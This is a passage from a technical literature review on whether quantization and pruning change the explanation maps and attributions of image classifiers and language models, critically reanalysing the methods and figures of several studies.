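Comparing the INT8 and INT4 maps can help test whether rounding caused the changes. Steps between neighbouring values are about 17 times larger at INT4, so an INT8 map should be much closer to the original than to the INT4 map. ResNet18 fits this pattern, with a LIME correlation of 0.83 between the original and INT8 but 0.56 between INT8 and INT4. DenseNet161 does not, because its INT8 and INT4 maps had a correlation of 0.994, higher than the 0.987 between the original and INT8. Some step other than rounding, common to both conversions, may have caused part of DenseNet161's small change.

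### LIME's sampling and the networks' confidence

The three LIME maps for EfficientNet-B0 differed substantially, with a correlation of only 0.16 between the INT8 and INT4 maps. Quantization could have caused these differences, but so could LIME's random sampling.

Rabbi and colleagues do not report how many samples LIME used, whether they fixed the random seed, or how well two runs on the same network agreed. DenseNet161's correlation of 0.99 implies that sampling noise was either very small for that network or the same in every run. It does not rule out noise in EfficientNet-B0's maps, because the same amount of noise lowers the correlation more when the patches' true scores are close together. Fixing the seed cancels the noise only if the original and compressed networks respond to the samples in nearly the same way.

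Suppose two independent LIME runs on the same network produce maps with a correlation of $r$, and $r is the same for the original and quantized networks. Noise then multiplies the true correlation between the two networks' maps by $r$. If $r$ were 0.5, the observed 0.23 for EfficientNet-B0 at INT8 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.46. If $r$ were 0.25, the true correlation would be about 0.9, and quantization would have changed the maps little. A second LIME run on the original network would show which value of $r$ is closer to the truth.

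The outputs may also have changed more than the paper's title, *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, suggests. Rabbi and colleagues mention a marginal reduction in accuracy but don't give each network's accuracy. For one picture of a bicycle, they report that VGG19 and DenseNet161 had a confidence of 1.00 at every precision, while EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at INT8, in a task where guessing gives 0.5.

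Quantization left the label unchanged but cut the bicycle class's lead in raw score from 2.5 to 0.16. One picture proves little, but this result fits the theory that small changes in the scores limit how much the map can change, whereas an unchanged label does not. Reporting the change in score alongside the change in the map for every picture would test this directly.

### Changed maps with similar faithfulness scores

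Rabbi and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests. For each map, they subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. A larger gap means a more faithful map.

| Network | Grad-CAM, original | Grad-CAM, INT8 | Grad-CAM, INT4 | LIME, original | LIME, INT8 | LIME, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
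| VGG19 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The Grad-CAM gap hardly changed in four of the networks and rose in EfficientNet-B0. The LIME gap fell by about a fifth in VGG19 at INT4 and by a third in ResNet18, but more than doubled in MobileNetV2. The original MobileNetV2's LIME maps had the smallest gap of all, so the quantized network's maps are not necessarily worse for having low similarity to them.

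Rabbi and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They infer from the faithfulness scores that quantization "does not noticeably change the features responsible for the original predictions", but they conclude from the similarity scores that it can substantially alter how a network reaches its decisions. If EfficientNet-B0's two LIME maps highlight different regions, then either the features it relies on have changed or at least one of the maps is inaccurate.

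These possibilities cannot be distinguished from the scores alone, because maps with similar gaps can identify different regions. For a picture of a bicycle, a map that ranks the front wheel first could score as well as one that ranks the back wheel first. The test may also be too weak to separate good maps from poor ones. Deletion ends with a black picture and insertion starts from a blurred one, so even a random ranking of the pixels could produce a gap. Without the score for a random ranking, it is unclear how faithful a map with a gap of 0.14 is.

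A researcher could run the deletion test on both the original and the quantized network, using each network's map in turn to set the order of deletion. If each network loses confidence faster with its own map than with the other's, the two networks rely on different regions. If the two maps lower confidence equally fast in both networks, the difference between the maps reveals little about how the networks make predictions.

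### Pictures whose label changed

Rabbi and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM maps moved almost completely for pictures that the original networks classified correctly but the quantized networks got wrong. At INT8, the average correlation between the original and quantized maps for each network ranged from −0.63 to −0.05 on the food pictures and from −0.36 to −0.11 on the vehicles, and the INT4 results were similar. The overlap of the top 20% of pixels was generally below 0.12, which is about the chance level. The researchers conclude that when quantization changes a prediction, the network usually relies on different regions.

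The negative correlations may have a simpler explanation. A Grad-CAM map explains one class, and the paper does not specify which class the maps of these pictures explain. If each map explains the label its own network gave, one map may show the evidence for pizza and the other the evidence for steak.

In a network with two classes, training pushes the two class scores in opposite directions, so the weighted sum of feature maps for steak is roughly the negative of the sum for pizza. Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part of each sum, so each map is zero wherever the other is positive. If the sums are normally distributed around zero, the two maps have a correlation of −0.47 even when they come from the same network. A tiny change in the scores that flips a borderline picture from pizza to steak could therefore produce the reported result without any change in what the network relies on. Explaining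 the same class in both networks would remove this ambiguity.

### Quantization on ImageNet

Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues (2024), in *Quantization Effects on Neural Networks Perception*, tested six networks on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They used Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) and the software's module for quantization-aware training. The table shows the correlation with the original network's maps.

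| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet-1.0 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| VGG16 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

EfficientNet-B0 was again the least stable network, and a VGG network was again among the most stable. But DenseNet-121 was the second least stable, whereas the larger DenseNet161 was the most stable in Rabbi and colleagues' experiment. The studies differ in their data, explainer, quantization method and size of DenseNet, so they do not justify choosing DenseNets for stable explanations.

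VGG16's correlation was 0.88 at both 16 and 8 bits. The steps at 16 bits are about 256 times finer, so rounding is unlikely to explain the change in its maps. Some other part of the conversion probably does, and it may have affected the other networks too.

Kerkouri and colleagues also compared the maps with a separate model's outlines of the most prominent object in each picture. One of their measures adds up the overlap between two maps after scaling each to a total of 1. By this measure, VGG16's agreement with the outlines rose from 0.44 to 0.66 after 8-bit quantization, while its maps from before and after quantization had an overlap of 0.92. These figures are inconsistent, because if 92% of a map's total stays in place, its overlap with any outline can change by at most 0.08. The correlation with the outlines, which does not have this problem, fell from 0.43 to 0.38 for VGG16 and from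 0.37 to 0.30 for EfficientNet-B0. The researchers report no accuracy figures.

In *Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment*, Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin (2023) compared the accuracy of public 8-bit versions of four small networks with that of the originals on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points for MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, by 1.0 for MobileNetV3 and by 2.6 for ShuffleNetV2.

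The explainer was EigenCAM, which finds the main pattern in the last layer's activations without using gradients or a class score. On a scale from 0 to 255, the typical difference between a pixel's scores before and after quantization was 29 for ResNet18 and between 80 and 97 for the other three networks. Two unrelated maps with evenly spread scores would differ by about 104, so these changes are very large.

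For each network, Rogers and colleagues then measured localization on the 5% of pictures whose maps had changed most. The scores were nearly the same before and after quantization. The quantized networks scored at most 0.11 percentage points higher, which is too little to support the paper's claim that they localize objects better.

Large changes in the maps with no change in localization may be a side effect of EigenCAM, which uses a principal component whose sign is arbitrary. Unless the software fixes the sign, a tiny change in the activations can reverse it, making the brightest parts of the map the darkest. A map with evenly spread values differs from its reverse by about 147, and the average difference in the selected pictures was between 144 and 167. If reversals were equally common in the original and quantized networks, average localization would stay the same, as it did. Correlating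 the most different pairs of maps would show how many are reversed copies, because those pairs would have strongly negative correlations.

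## Experiments that test a pruned network's own explanations

The experiments in the previous section mostly judged a compressed network's maps by how closely they resembled the original network's maps. Other researchers score the pruned network's maps without that comparison. They check whether a map identifies the pixels that the pruned network relies on, concentrates on a few pixels, or falls on the object in the picture. Several of them found that pruning did not make the maps worse, and some found that it improved them.

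### Concepts inside pruned networks

An early study, *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019), examined the network's internal units instead of attribution maps. It considered whether surplus weights might obscure what a network has learned, so that pruning makes the network easier to interpret, or might give it room to represent recognizable concepts, so that pruning makes it harder to interpret.

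In "Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks", Frankle and Bau pruned the image classifier ResNet-50 in rounds. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They then measured how much the image regions that strongly activated each of 2,048 units overlapped with regions people had labelled as particular colours, textures, objects or scenes. They counted a unit as interpretable if its regions and those labelled with a concept had an intersection over union above 0.05.

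The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until 83% of the weights had been pruned, when accuracy also began to fall. It never rose, so neither hypothesis held. After 89% pruning, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept, which is about 56% of the original units. Some of the others might have changed from retraining alone, but the experiment had no retrained, unpruned network for comparison.

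*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) instead uses pruning as part of the explainer. The method removes the neurons that matter least for one picture before it computes the gradient. Removing about half the neurons left the output unchanged and made the attribution maps more informative. Removing more than 80% changed the output and made the maps worse. Because the method prunes the network separately for each picture, these results do not apply to permanent pruning.

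### Concentration and faithfulness on ImageNette

The experiments in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* used ResNet-18 and ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The researchers removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values, retrained the network and repeated the cycle. Accuracy was 84.2% before pruning and 84.0% with 70% of the weights removed. In between, it ranged from 83.1% (at 10% pruning) to 85.6% (at 30%) with no clear trend, so chance probably explains much of the variation.

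They measured how concentrated each map was with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If $s_1, \dots, s_d$ are the absolute scores of the $d$ pixels, sorted from smallest to largest, the index is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

For a four-pixel picture, scores of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0, scores of (0, 0, 1, 1) give 0.5, and scores of (0, 0, 0, 1) give 0.75. With many pixels, the maximum is close to 1.

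The Gini index does not depend on where the high scores are, so a map with one bright pixel in an empty corner gets the maximum value. It does depend on the explainer. If the gradient is normally distributed noise, its map has a Gini index of about 0.41. Multiplying the same noise by a picture that is black except for a fifth of its pixels raises the index to about 0.88, although the map still contains no information about the network. Integrated gradients includes a similar multiplication, which may be why its maps were more concentrated than plain gradients at every level of pruning.

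The test of faithfulness was ROAD (Remove and Debias), which removes the highest-scoring pixels in steps and records the network's accuracy after each step. It replaces each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which looks more natural than a black patch. A map counts as more faithful if accuracy falls faster. The summary score is the average fall from the starting accuracy over all the steps, known as the area over the perturbation curve. If accuracy starts at 84% and falls to 60%, 40% and 30%, the average fall is about 41 percentage points.

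| | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration (Gini index) | Highest near 10% pruning | Highest near 20% pruning |
| Faithfulness (ROAD) | Better than without pruning at most levels, best at 20% | Little change up to 20% pruning, better beyond 30%, best at 50–70% |
| Appearance | Slightly sharper up to 30% pruning | Sharper up to 30% pruning, noisier at 50–70% |

The integrated gradients maps scored best on faithfulness at the pruning levels where they looked worst. This could happen if the heavily pruned networks relied on scattered cues, because an accurate map of such a network would also be scattered.

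A concept analysis gives this explanation some support. The researchers used CRAFT, a method that cuts pictures into patches, groups the patches by the network's internal response and estimates how much each group, or concept, affects the output. For the class "parachute", the unpruned network's most important concept was a brightly coloured canopy against a blue sky. The concepts stayed mostly recognizable up to 20% pruning. At 30%, the second most important concept consisted of water and shorelines. At 70%, the top concept still contained parachutes, but most of the others mixed in text, unrelated textures and structures. The researchers judged the concepts by eye and describe only one class.

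Each pruned network was also retrained, so its maps could differ from the unpruned network's because of retraining alone, as the experiments with random seeds showed. Retraining the unpruned network several times from the same starting weights, with the data in a different order each time, would show how much the Gini index and ROAD results vary by chance.

### Traffic signs

Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, tested much lighter pruning on traffic-sign classifiers, using the American LISA and German GTSRB data sets. They removed about 20% of individual weights or 10% of whole structures such as filters. They pruned some networks before training and others afterwards, with and without fine-tuning. They generated explanations with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

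The table shows the results for VGG-16 on the American signs, where the unpruned network was 97.6% accurate. The changes in the Gini index are relative to that network and cover all three explainers.

| When they pruned | Accuracy | Change in Gini index, individual weights removed | Change in Gini index, whole structures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.3–94.5% | −0.06 to −0.04 | −0.25 to −0.21 |
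| After training, with fine-tuning | 94.9–95.4% | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0 |
| After training, without fine-tuning | 93.8–94.8% | 0 | 0 |

Pruning after training had almost no effect on concentration, and pruning before training reduced it. On the German signs, no pruned network's maps were more concentrated than the unpruned network's. Suwal and colleagues acknowledge that concentration did not rise but consider the pruned networks' maps visually clearer.

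In the ROAD test of faithfulness, nearly all the pruned VGG-16 networks lost accuracy faster than the unpruned one on the American signs, but the accuracy curves overlapped on the German signs. The paper's conclusion that pruning "consistently enhances interpretability" is therefore based on one data set and on the appearance of the maps.

Suwal and colleagues argue that pruning shrinks the gradient and so makes maps less noisy. But shrinking every score equally changes neither the pixels' order nor the Gini index, so it cannot explain better results on either measure.

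For ResNet-18 on the American signs, the unpruned network's ROAD curve was almost flat, which the paper presents as evidence that the network's maps were unfaithful. A flat curve could also mean that the network recognized the signs from whatever pixels remained. Removing pixels in random order would help distinguish these possibilities, but neither this paper nor the ImageNette paper describes such a control.

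### Removal tests on fragile networks

The result of a removal test depends on how sensitive the network is to missing pixels, as well as on the map. Suppose that an original network and its pruned version both have an accuracy of 84%, and that removing a random fifth of the pixels lowers accuracy to 80% for the original and 50% for the pruned network. If removing the highest-scoring fifth lowers accuracy to 50% for the original and 40% for the pruned network, the pruned network has the steeper curve. But removing the pixels its map scores highest lowers accuracy by only 10 points more than removing random pixels, compared with 30 points more for the original network.

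*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reports this pattern in DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, fine-tuned the pruned network, and fine-tuned an unpruned copy as a control. The deletion test replaced pixels with zeros, in the order given by the map or at random. A smaller area under the curve means confidence fell faster.

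| Network | Area, map's order | Area, random order | Reduction due to the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.216 | 0.394 | 45% |
| Fine-tuned without pruning | 0.210 | 0.385 | 45% |
| 70% pruned | 0.180 | 0.317 | 43% |
| 90% pruned | 0.084 | 0.093 | 10% |

The pruned networks' confidence fell faster whether Zhang deleted pixels in the map's order or at random. Pruning had made the networks more fragile, which made the maps look better when judged by the map's order alone. The last column corrects for this by dividing the map's advantage by the area for random order. On this measure, 70% pruning hardly affected the maps and 90% pruning removed most of their advantage.

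Insertion gives a different result for the heavily pruned network. The map's advantage over random order was 0.20 for the original network, 0.32 for the fine-tuned control, 0.35 after 70% pruning and 0.26 after 90% pruning. By this measure, the 90% pruned network's maps were better than the original's but worse than the control's. *EvalAttAI* (2023) also notes that insertion and deletion can give contradictory results.

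Most of the improvement in insertion came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone raised the network's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89, which also raises the insertion curve. In a comparison between the original network and a pruned, fine-tuned one, this effect would have looked like a result of pruning.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) argue that removing pixels step by step is unsuitable for comparing different networks, partly because the result depends on how confident each network tends to be. They propose dividing the image into 16 patches, deleting one at a time, and calculating the rank correlation between each patch's total attribution score and the fall in the network's output. If deleting three patches lowers one network's output by 1, 2 and 4 and another's by 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, so the second network's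 greater sensitivity does not raise its rank correlation.

Hesse and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on pictures with randomly deleted patches, so that the altered pictures would resemble pictures it was trained on. Explanation maps scored lower for deeper and wider networks, which suggests that smaller ones may be easier to explain. But they did not test pruning, and removing individual weights does not change a network's depth or width.

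### Maps that fall on the object

Cassano and colleagues pruned two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and Swin, in rounds until almost no weights were left. After each round, they kept the surviving weights at their current values and repeated the full training schedule. They measured how much of each explanation map's total score (relevance mass accuracy) and how many of its highest-scoring pixels (relevance rank accuracy) fell inside the outlines of objects in Pascal VOC photographs.

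Suppose an object covers 300 of a picture's 1,000 pixels. A map with the same score everywhere has a mass accuracy of 0.3, so that is the chance level. A map with all its score on one pixel of the object has a mass accuracy of 1, but its rank accuracy is only about 0.3, because the other 299 of the top 300 places go to pixels tied at zero.

Cassano and colleagues looked for "sweet spots", pruning levels at which both accuracy and localization were better than in the unpruned network. They found one at 15% for ResNet18 and one at 25.8% for ResNet50. Swin had a partial one at 50%, where the mass accuracy of Guided Grad-CAM got worse. ViT-B/32 had none. As pruning increased, less of the score in its integrated gradients maps fell on the object, while its attention maps stayed stable.

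Some sweet spots are likely to appear by chance. Suppose pruning has no effect, so the original and three lightly pruned networks differ only because of random variation in training. If accuracy and localization vary independently, there is a 48% chance that at least one pruned network beats the original on both. Requiring several localization scores to improve would lower this chance, though perhaps not by much, since the scores probably rise and fall together. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would show whether the sweet spots stay at the same pruning levels.

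In the two ResNets, localization held steady or improved even as heavy pruning reduced accuracy. Cassano and colleagues suggest that pruning may make the maps clearer while reducing performance. But a network can focus on the object and still misidentify it. In one example, the unpruned ResNet50 classified a tench, a freshwater fish, as a sturgeon. With further pruning, it classified the fish as a chameleon and then as a Komodo dragon, while the maps increasingly highlighted the fish's scales and the pattern of a net. The scales are part of the fish, so highlighting them counts as good localization, although they may be why the network classified it as a reptile.

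Convolutional networks may also retain information about where objects are after losing much of their ability to classify them. Cassano and colleagues ran a separate test that locates objects directly from a network's internal features, without an explainer. ResNet18 did best at 85% pruning. Grad-CAM computes a weighted sum of the network's feature maps, so if most of them respond to the object, the result will highlight the object whatever weight each map receives.

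### Networks with several tasks

*A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations* (Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that perform several tasks on the same picture: labelling each pixel with a type of object, estimating its distance from the camera, and estimating which way the surface faces at that point.

Grad-CAM explains a class score, but distance and direction are continuous quantities. The researchers therefore divided distances into five bands and directions into eight groups, then explained each one as if it were a class. To test the explanations' faithfulness, they divided each image into patches, removed the patches in order of their average Grad-CAM score, and measured how much the output changed.

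Unstructured pruning hardly affected faithfulness up to 90% pruning, the highest level tested. With structured pruning, faithfulness was stable up to about 75% for distance estimation and fell at around 90% for labelling. But each pruning method was used on a different network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of structured pruning.

Demetriou and colleagues consider the risk to explanations small because performance also drops sharply at the pruning levels where faithfulness falls, and nobody would deploy such a network. In distance estimation, errors grew while faithfulness was still stable, so checking performance would have given an earlier warning than checking the maps. Their conclusion depends on the removal test, which did not include a comparison with removal in random order and could have missed a decline in the maps if the networks were also becoming more fragile.

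### Why the findings appear to conflict

Studies that compare maps before and after pruning tend to report damage, while those in this section often report none. The table sorts the main pruning results by research question and test method. *DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness* (Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues, 2023), one of the before-and-after comparisons, correlated networks' relevance maps from before and after filter removal.

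| Study | Question about the maps | Training after pruning | Amount removed | Network | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Like the original's? On the object? | Fine-tuning | 60–97% of weights | VGG16 | Cosine similarity, localization AUC | Small to moderate changes in similarity, worse localization |
| Mantowksy and colleagues | Like the original's? | Not stated | Up to 80% | VGG16 | Correlation | Fell as accuracy fell |
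| Khalid and colleagues, smallest weights | Like the original's? Faithful? | None | 5–95% of weights | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | Top-20% overlap, masking | Both held, then collapsed along with accuracy |
| Khalid and colleagues, SNIP and GraSP | Like the original's? Faithful? | Full training | 5–95% of weights | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | Top-20% overlap, masking | Similarity fell, faithfulness held |
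| *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* | Faithful? Concentrated? | Reset and retrained | 10–70% of weights | ResNet-18 | ROAD, Gini index | Improved at some levels |
| Suwal and colleagues | Faithful? Concentrated? | With and without | 10–20% | VGG-16, ResNet-18 | ROAD, Gini index | ROAD better on one data set, no general gain in concentration |
| Cassano and colleagues | On the object? | Full schedule each round | Up to nearly 100% of weights | ResNets, ViT-B/32, Swin | Relevance mass and rank | Held or rose in ResNets, mixed or worse in transformers |
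| Demetriou and colleagues | Faithful? | Varied by method | 50–94% | DeepLab, SegNet-MTAN | Patch removal | Held up to 75–90% |
| Zhang | Faithful? | Fine-tuning, with unpruned control | 70% and 90% of weights | DeiT-III | Deletion against random order | Held at 70%, fell at 90% |

Much of the conflict comes from the difference between similarity and faithfulness. Khalid and colleagues pruned networks with GraSP, and Rabbi and colleagues quantized an EfficientNet-B0. In both cases, the compressed network's maps differed from the original network's but scored about as well on removal tests of faithfulness.

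Khalid and colleagues' masking score measures the average relative fall in confidence, so a fragile network can inflate it. Damage can also lower it. In their randomly pruned networks, the score dropped to nearly zero soon after pruning began, probably because the output no longer depended much on the picture. The steady score for SNIP and GraSP is therefore reasonable evidence that the maps still marked regions that mattered, but weak evidence that they were as accurate as before.

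The amount of pruning explains much of the remaining conflict between these experiments. In most of them, maps deteriorated seriously only at levels where accuracy was also falling. Mantowksy and colleagues saw this even within one network. With HRank pruning, both accuracy and map similarity held up until about 55% compression, whereas with two other methods accuracy began to fall substantially at 25% compression and similarity declined steadily.

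### Disagreements that remain

These studies do not settle whether pruning can make maps more faithful or only leaves them as faithful as before. The ROAD results suggest an improvement on ImageNette and the American traffic signs, but not on the German signs. Zhang's experiment, which included a random-order control and an unpruned network with the same fine-tuning, found no improvement in the deletion test. The better-controlled evidence therefore favours the view that moderate pruning preserves faithfulness rather than improving it, although this evidence comes from a transformer and a different explainer.

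Park and colleagues also disagree with Cassano and colleagues about whether pruning worsens localization. Both pruned convolutional networks, trained them further and compared Grad-CAM maps with object outlines from Pascal VOC, but Park and colleagues found that localization worsened in VGG16, while Cassano and colleagues found that it held steady in the ResNets. The choice of measure can explain only part of this difference. In the earlier example of faint scores moving from the object to the background, the AUC falls from 1 to 0.2, while relevance mass accuracy falls only to 0.8. But relevance rank accuracy also falls to 0.2, so Cassano and colleagues should have noticed such a change. The architecture or the retraining may be responsible, since Park and colleagues fine-tuned at a hundredth of the original learning rate, while Cassano and colleagues repeated the whole training schedule.

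Results on concepts differ too. Frankle and Bau found that concepts survived until accuracy fell, but CRAFT's concepts for parachutes began to blur at 30% pruning, without any loss of accuracy. This may be because Frankle and Bau counted units that matched human labels across many concepts, and a network could keep all of those units while relying on a different mixture of them for one class. Running both methods on the same pruned network would test this explanation.

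The evidence is least settled for pruning without fine-tuning. Suwal and colleagues found no loss of concentration in the scores, which is closer to Khalid and colleagues' finding that maps stay stable under light pruning than to Tan's finding of corrupted explanations. However, the Gini index would not detect scores that moved to other pixels. In language models, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that removing attention layers can make LIME explanations less faithful, and that changes in faithfulness do not consistently follow changes in accuracy.

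## Human ratings and studies of language models

Removal tests measure how a network's output changes when pixels are removed. Some researchers instead ask people whether an explanation makes sense. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because raters see the picture and the highlighted regions but not how the network reached its output.

### Ratings of a pruned classifier's maps

In *Less is More*, Weber, Merkle and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that people would find a network with fewer weights easier to understand. They trained VGG16 on ImageNette, removed its smallest weights in rounds and retrained it. They pruned only the convolutional layers, which hold about a tenth of VGG16's 138 million weights. Their compression rate is the ratio of original to remaining weights in those layers, so a rate of 2 removed half of those weights, or only about 5% of the whole network.

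The raters were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In a preliminary study, they saw a photograph between two Grad-CAM maps, one from the original network and one from a pruned network, without knowing which was which. They chose the algorithm that seemed "more reasonable" or called it a tie. At a rate of 2, 39% of answers were ties, and raters preferred the pruned network in 53% of the rest. At a rate of 32, only 13% were ties, and raters preferred the pruned network in 47% of the rest. Heavy pruning evidently changed the maps enough for raters to notice, but they were nearly as likely to prefer the pruned network's map as the original's.

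The main experiment collected 15,000 answers comparing pruning rates of 1 (no pruning), 2, 4 and 8 on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. Every average preference was within 0.03 of zero. The largest, 0.027 in favour of a rate of 8 over no pruning, is equivalent to one answer in 37 moving by one point. Given how widely the answers varied, it is at most about 1.3 standard errors from zero, so chance could easily have produced it.

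The raters also hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These preferences are too weak to support Weber and colleagues' conclusion that mild pruning helps people understand the network.

In a second experiment, the researchers hid the 90% of each photograph with the lowest scores on the map and asked workers to name the object. Agreement was much higher (0.76), because this question has a right answer. Workers were right 85.8% of the time with the original network's maps, 86.4% at a rate of 2, and between 81% and 82% at rates of 4, 8 and 32. At a rate of 2, which the researchers call a sweet spot, workers gave 14 more right answers out of 2,500 than with the original network's maps.

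The decline was larger at higher rates, but it depended on the object. Success with parachutes fell from 88% to 71% at a rate of 4, while success with dogs rose from 90% to 97% at a rate of 8. CRAFT also found water and shorelines among a pruned ResNet-18's most important concepts for the parachute class, so pruned networks may rely more on a parachute's surroundings.

If a network relies on cues outside the object, a faithful map would make the naming task harder. Weber and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a person with a chainsaw, where the original network's map highlights the person's pose and a tree. Only one of five workers named the chainsaw from that map, while all five named it when the map came from the network pruned at a rate of 4, which highlights the saw itself. Maps that fall on the object do better on this task, so it is closer to a test of localization than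 of faithfulness.

### Computed scores and written explanations

Explanations of language models come in two forms. A token attribution is the text equivalent of a map. A separate procedure, such as LIME or SHAP, scores each word or word fragment (token) in the input. A self-explanation is text the model writes about its own answer, such as "negative, because the reviewer calls the plot dull".

LIME's score for "dull" may be inaccurate, but it comes from measuring how the model's output changes when LIME removes words. The model generates a self-explanation in the same way as any other text, without such a measurement, so the explanation could cite "dull" even if deleting that word would not change the model's answer.

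Compression can therefore change how a model reaches its answer without changing the reason it writes down, or damage its writing while leaving that process unchanged.

### Token attributions after pruning and quantization

Few studies have computed token attributions for compressed language models. The most direct, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 of the 32 or 36 attention layers in each of five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers that changed their input least. It applied LIME and Kernel SHAP to 200 texts from each of eight data sets and averaged the results over three random seeds.

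Their main measure of faithfulness was comprehensiveness, the average fall in the model's confidence when they removed the top-scoring tokens:

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\big[p(x)-p(x\setminus r_k)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the model's confidence in its original answer, and $r_k$ is the top $10k$% of tokens. This is the same kind of average as the ROAD score for image classifiers, but uses confidence instead of accuracy. A companion measure, sufficiency, is the fall in confidence when only the top tokens are kept, so a smaller value is better.

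Top-scoring tokens stayed similar after light pruning and generally diverged as more layers were removed. Comprehensiveness often fell too, but its changes did not match those in accuracy. The table gives some examples for LIME. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, ARC Easy contains school science questions, and SST-2 contains film reviews to label as positive or negative.

| Model and data | Layers removed | Accuracy before and after | Comprehensiveness before and after |
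|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ARC Easy | 8 | 81%, 80% | 0.27, 0.28 |
| Llama-2 7B, BoolQ | 8 | 78%, 77% | 0.28, 0.11 |
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 1 | 82%, 82% | 0.38, 0.09 |
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 4 | 82%, 82% | 0.38, 0.34 |
| Llama-3 8B, SST-2 | 16 | 78%, 49% | 0.11, 0.24 |

In the last row, the pruned model did no better than guessing, yet its explanations scored more than twice as high as the original's. As with pruned image classifiers, a fragile model can lose confidence no matter which tokens are removed. The researchers acknowledge that both measures depend on the model's confidence, but they do not compare the results with those from removing random tokens. The scores therefore show that the models' response to missing words changed unpredictably, but not that the explanations became inaccurate.

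Four people also marked the relevant words in a small sample of texts. The match between these words and LIME's top words stayed broadly stable as layers were removed, while comprehensiveness varied widely. Comparing the explanations only with the human annotations would therefore have shown little change.

The closest work on quantized models, Singh and Sajjad's *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), scores neurons instead of comparing tokens. Singh and Sajjad applied integrated gradients to five models and counted the high-scoring neurons in three layers of each. Four-bit quantization reduced the count from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B and raised it from 1,280 to 1,393 in Llama-2-7B. They saw no drastic change overall, but two models with equal counts could still rely on different words.

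*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced a model's factual answers to individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, quantization reduced the contributions of the 300 most important neurons, especially in the last layers. This result again concerns the model's internals rather than the words it relies on.

*Fine-Grained Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision Language Models with Quantization-Aware Integrated Gradients* (2026) attributes the difference between the original and quantized models' outputs to individual tokens, then uses these scores to reduce the error on the most sensitive tokens. The same calculation could show which words make the outputs of two finished models differ.

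A direct study would run LIME or SHAP on the same texts before and after quantization, and repeat each run to measure sampling noise. For fine-tuned models, it would also need copies retrained with different random seeds, since changing the seed alone can greatly change their attribution maps.

### Self-explanations of quantized models

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested six models: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. They compared the originals with versions from three post-training quantization techniques:

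- GPTQ rounds the weights layer by layer and estimates which ones it can round with the least effect on the output.
- AWQ scales up the weights that matter most to the activations before rounding, which protects them from error.
- BitsAndBytes keeps unusually large values in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 8 or 4.

The models wrote two kinds of self-explanation. For a natural language explanation, the model was prompted to think step by step before answering, so the explanation may have influenced the answer and isn't strictly post-hoc. For a counterfactual, the model edited the input as little as possible to change its answer. The five data sets covered logical relations between sentences (eSNLI), health claims (HealthFC), common-sense questions (ECQA), news topics (AG News) and film reviews (IMDb).

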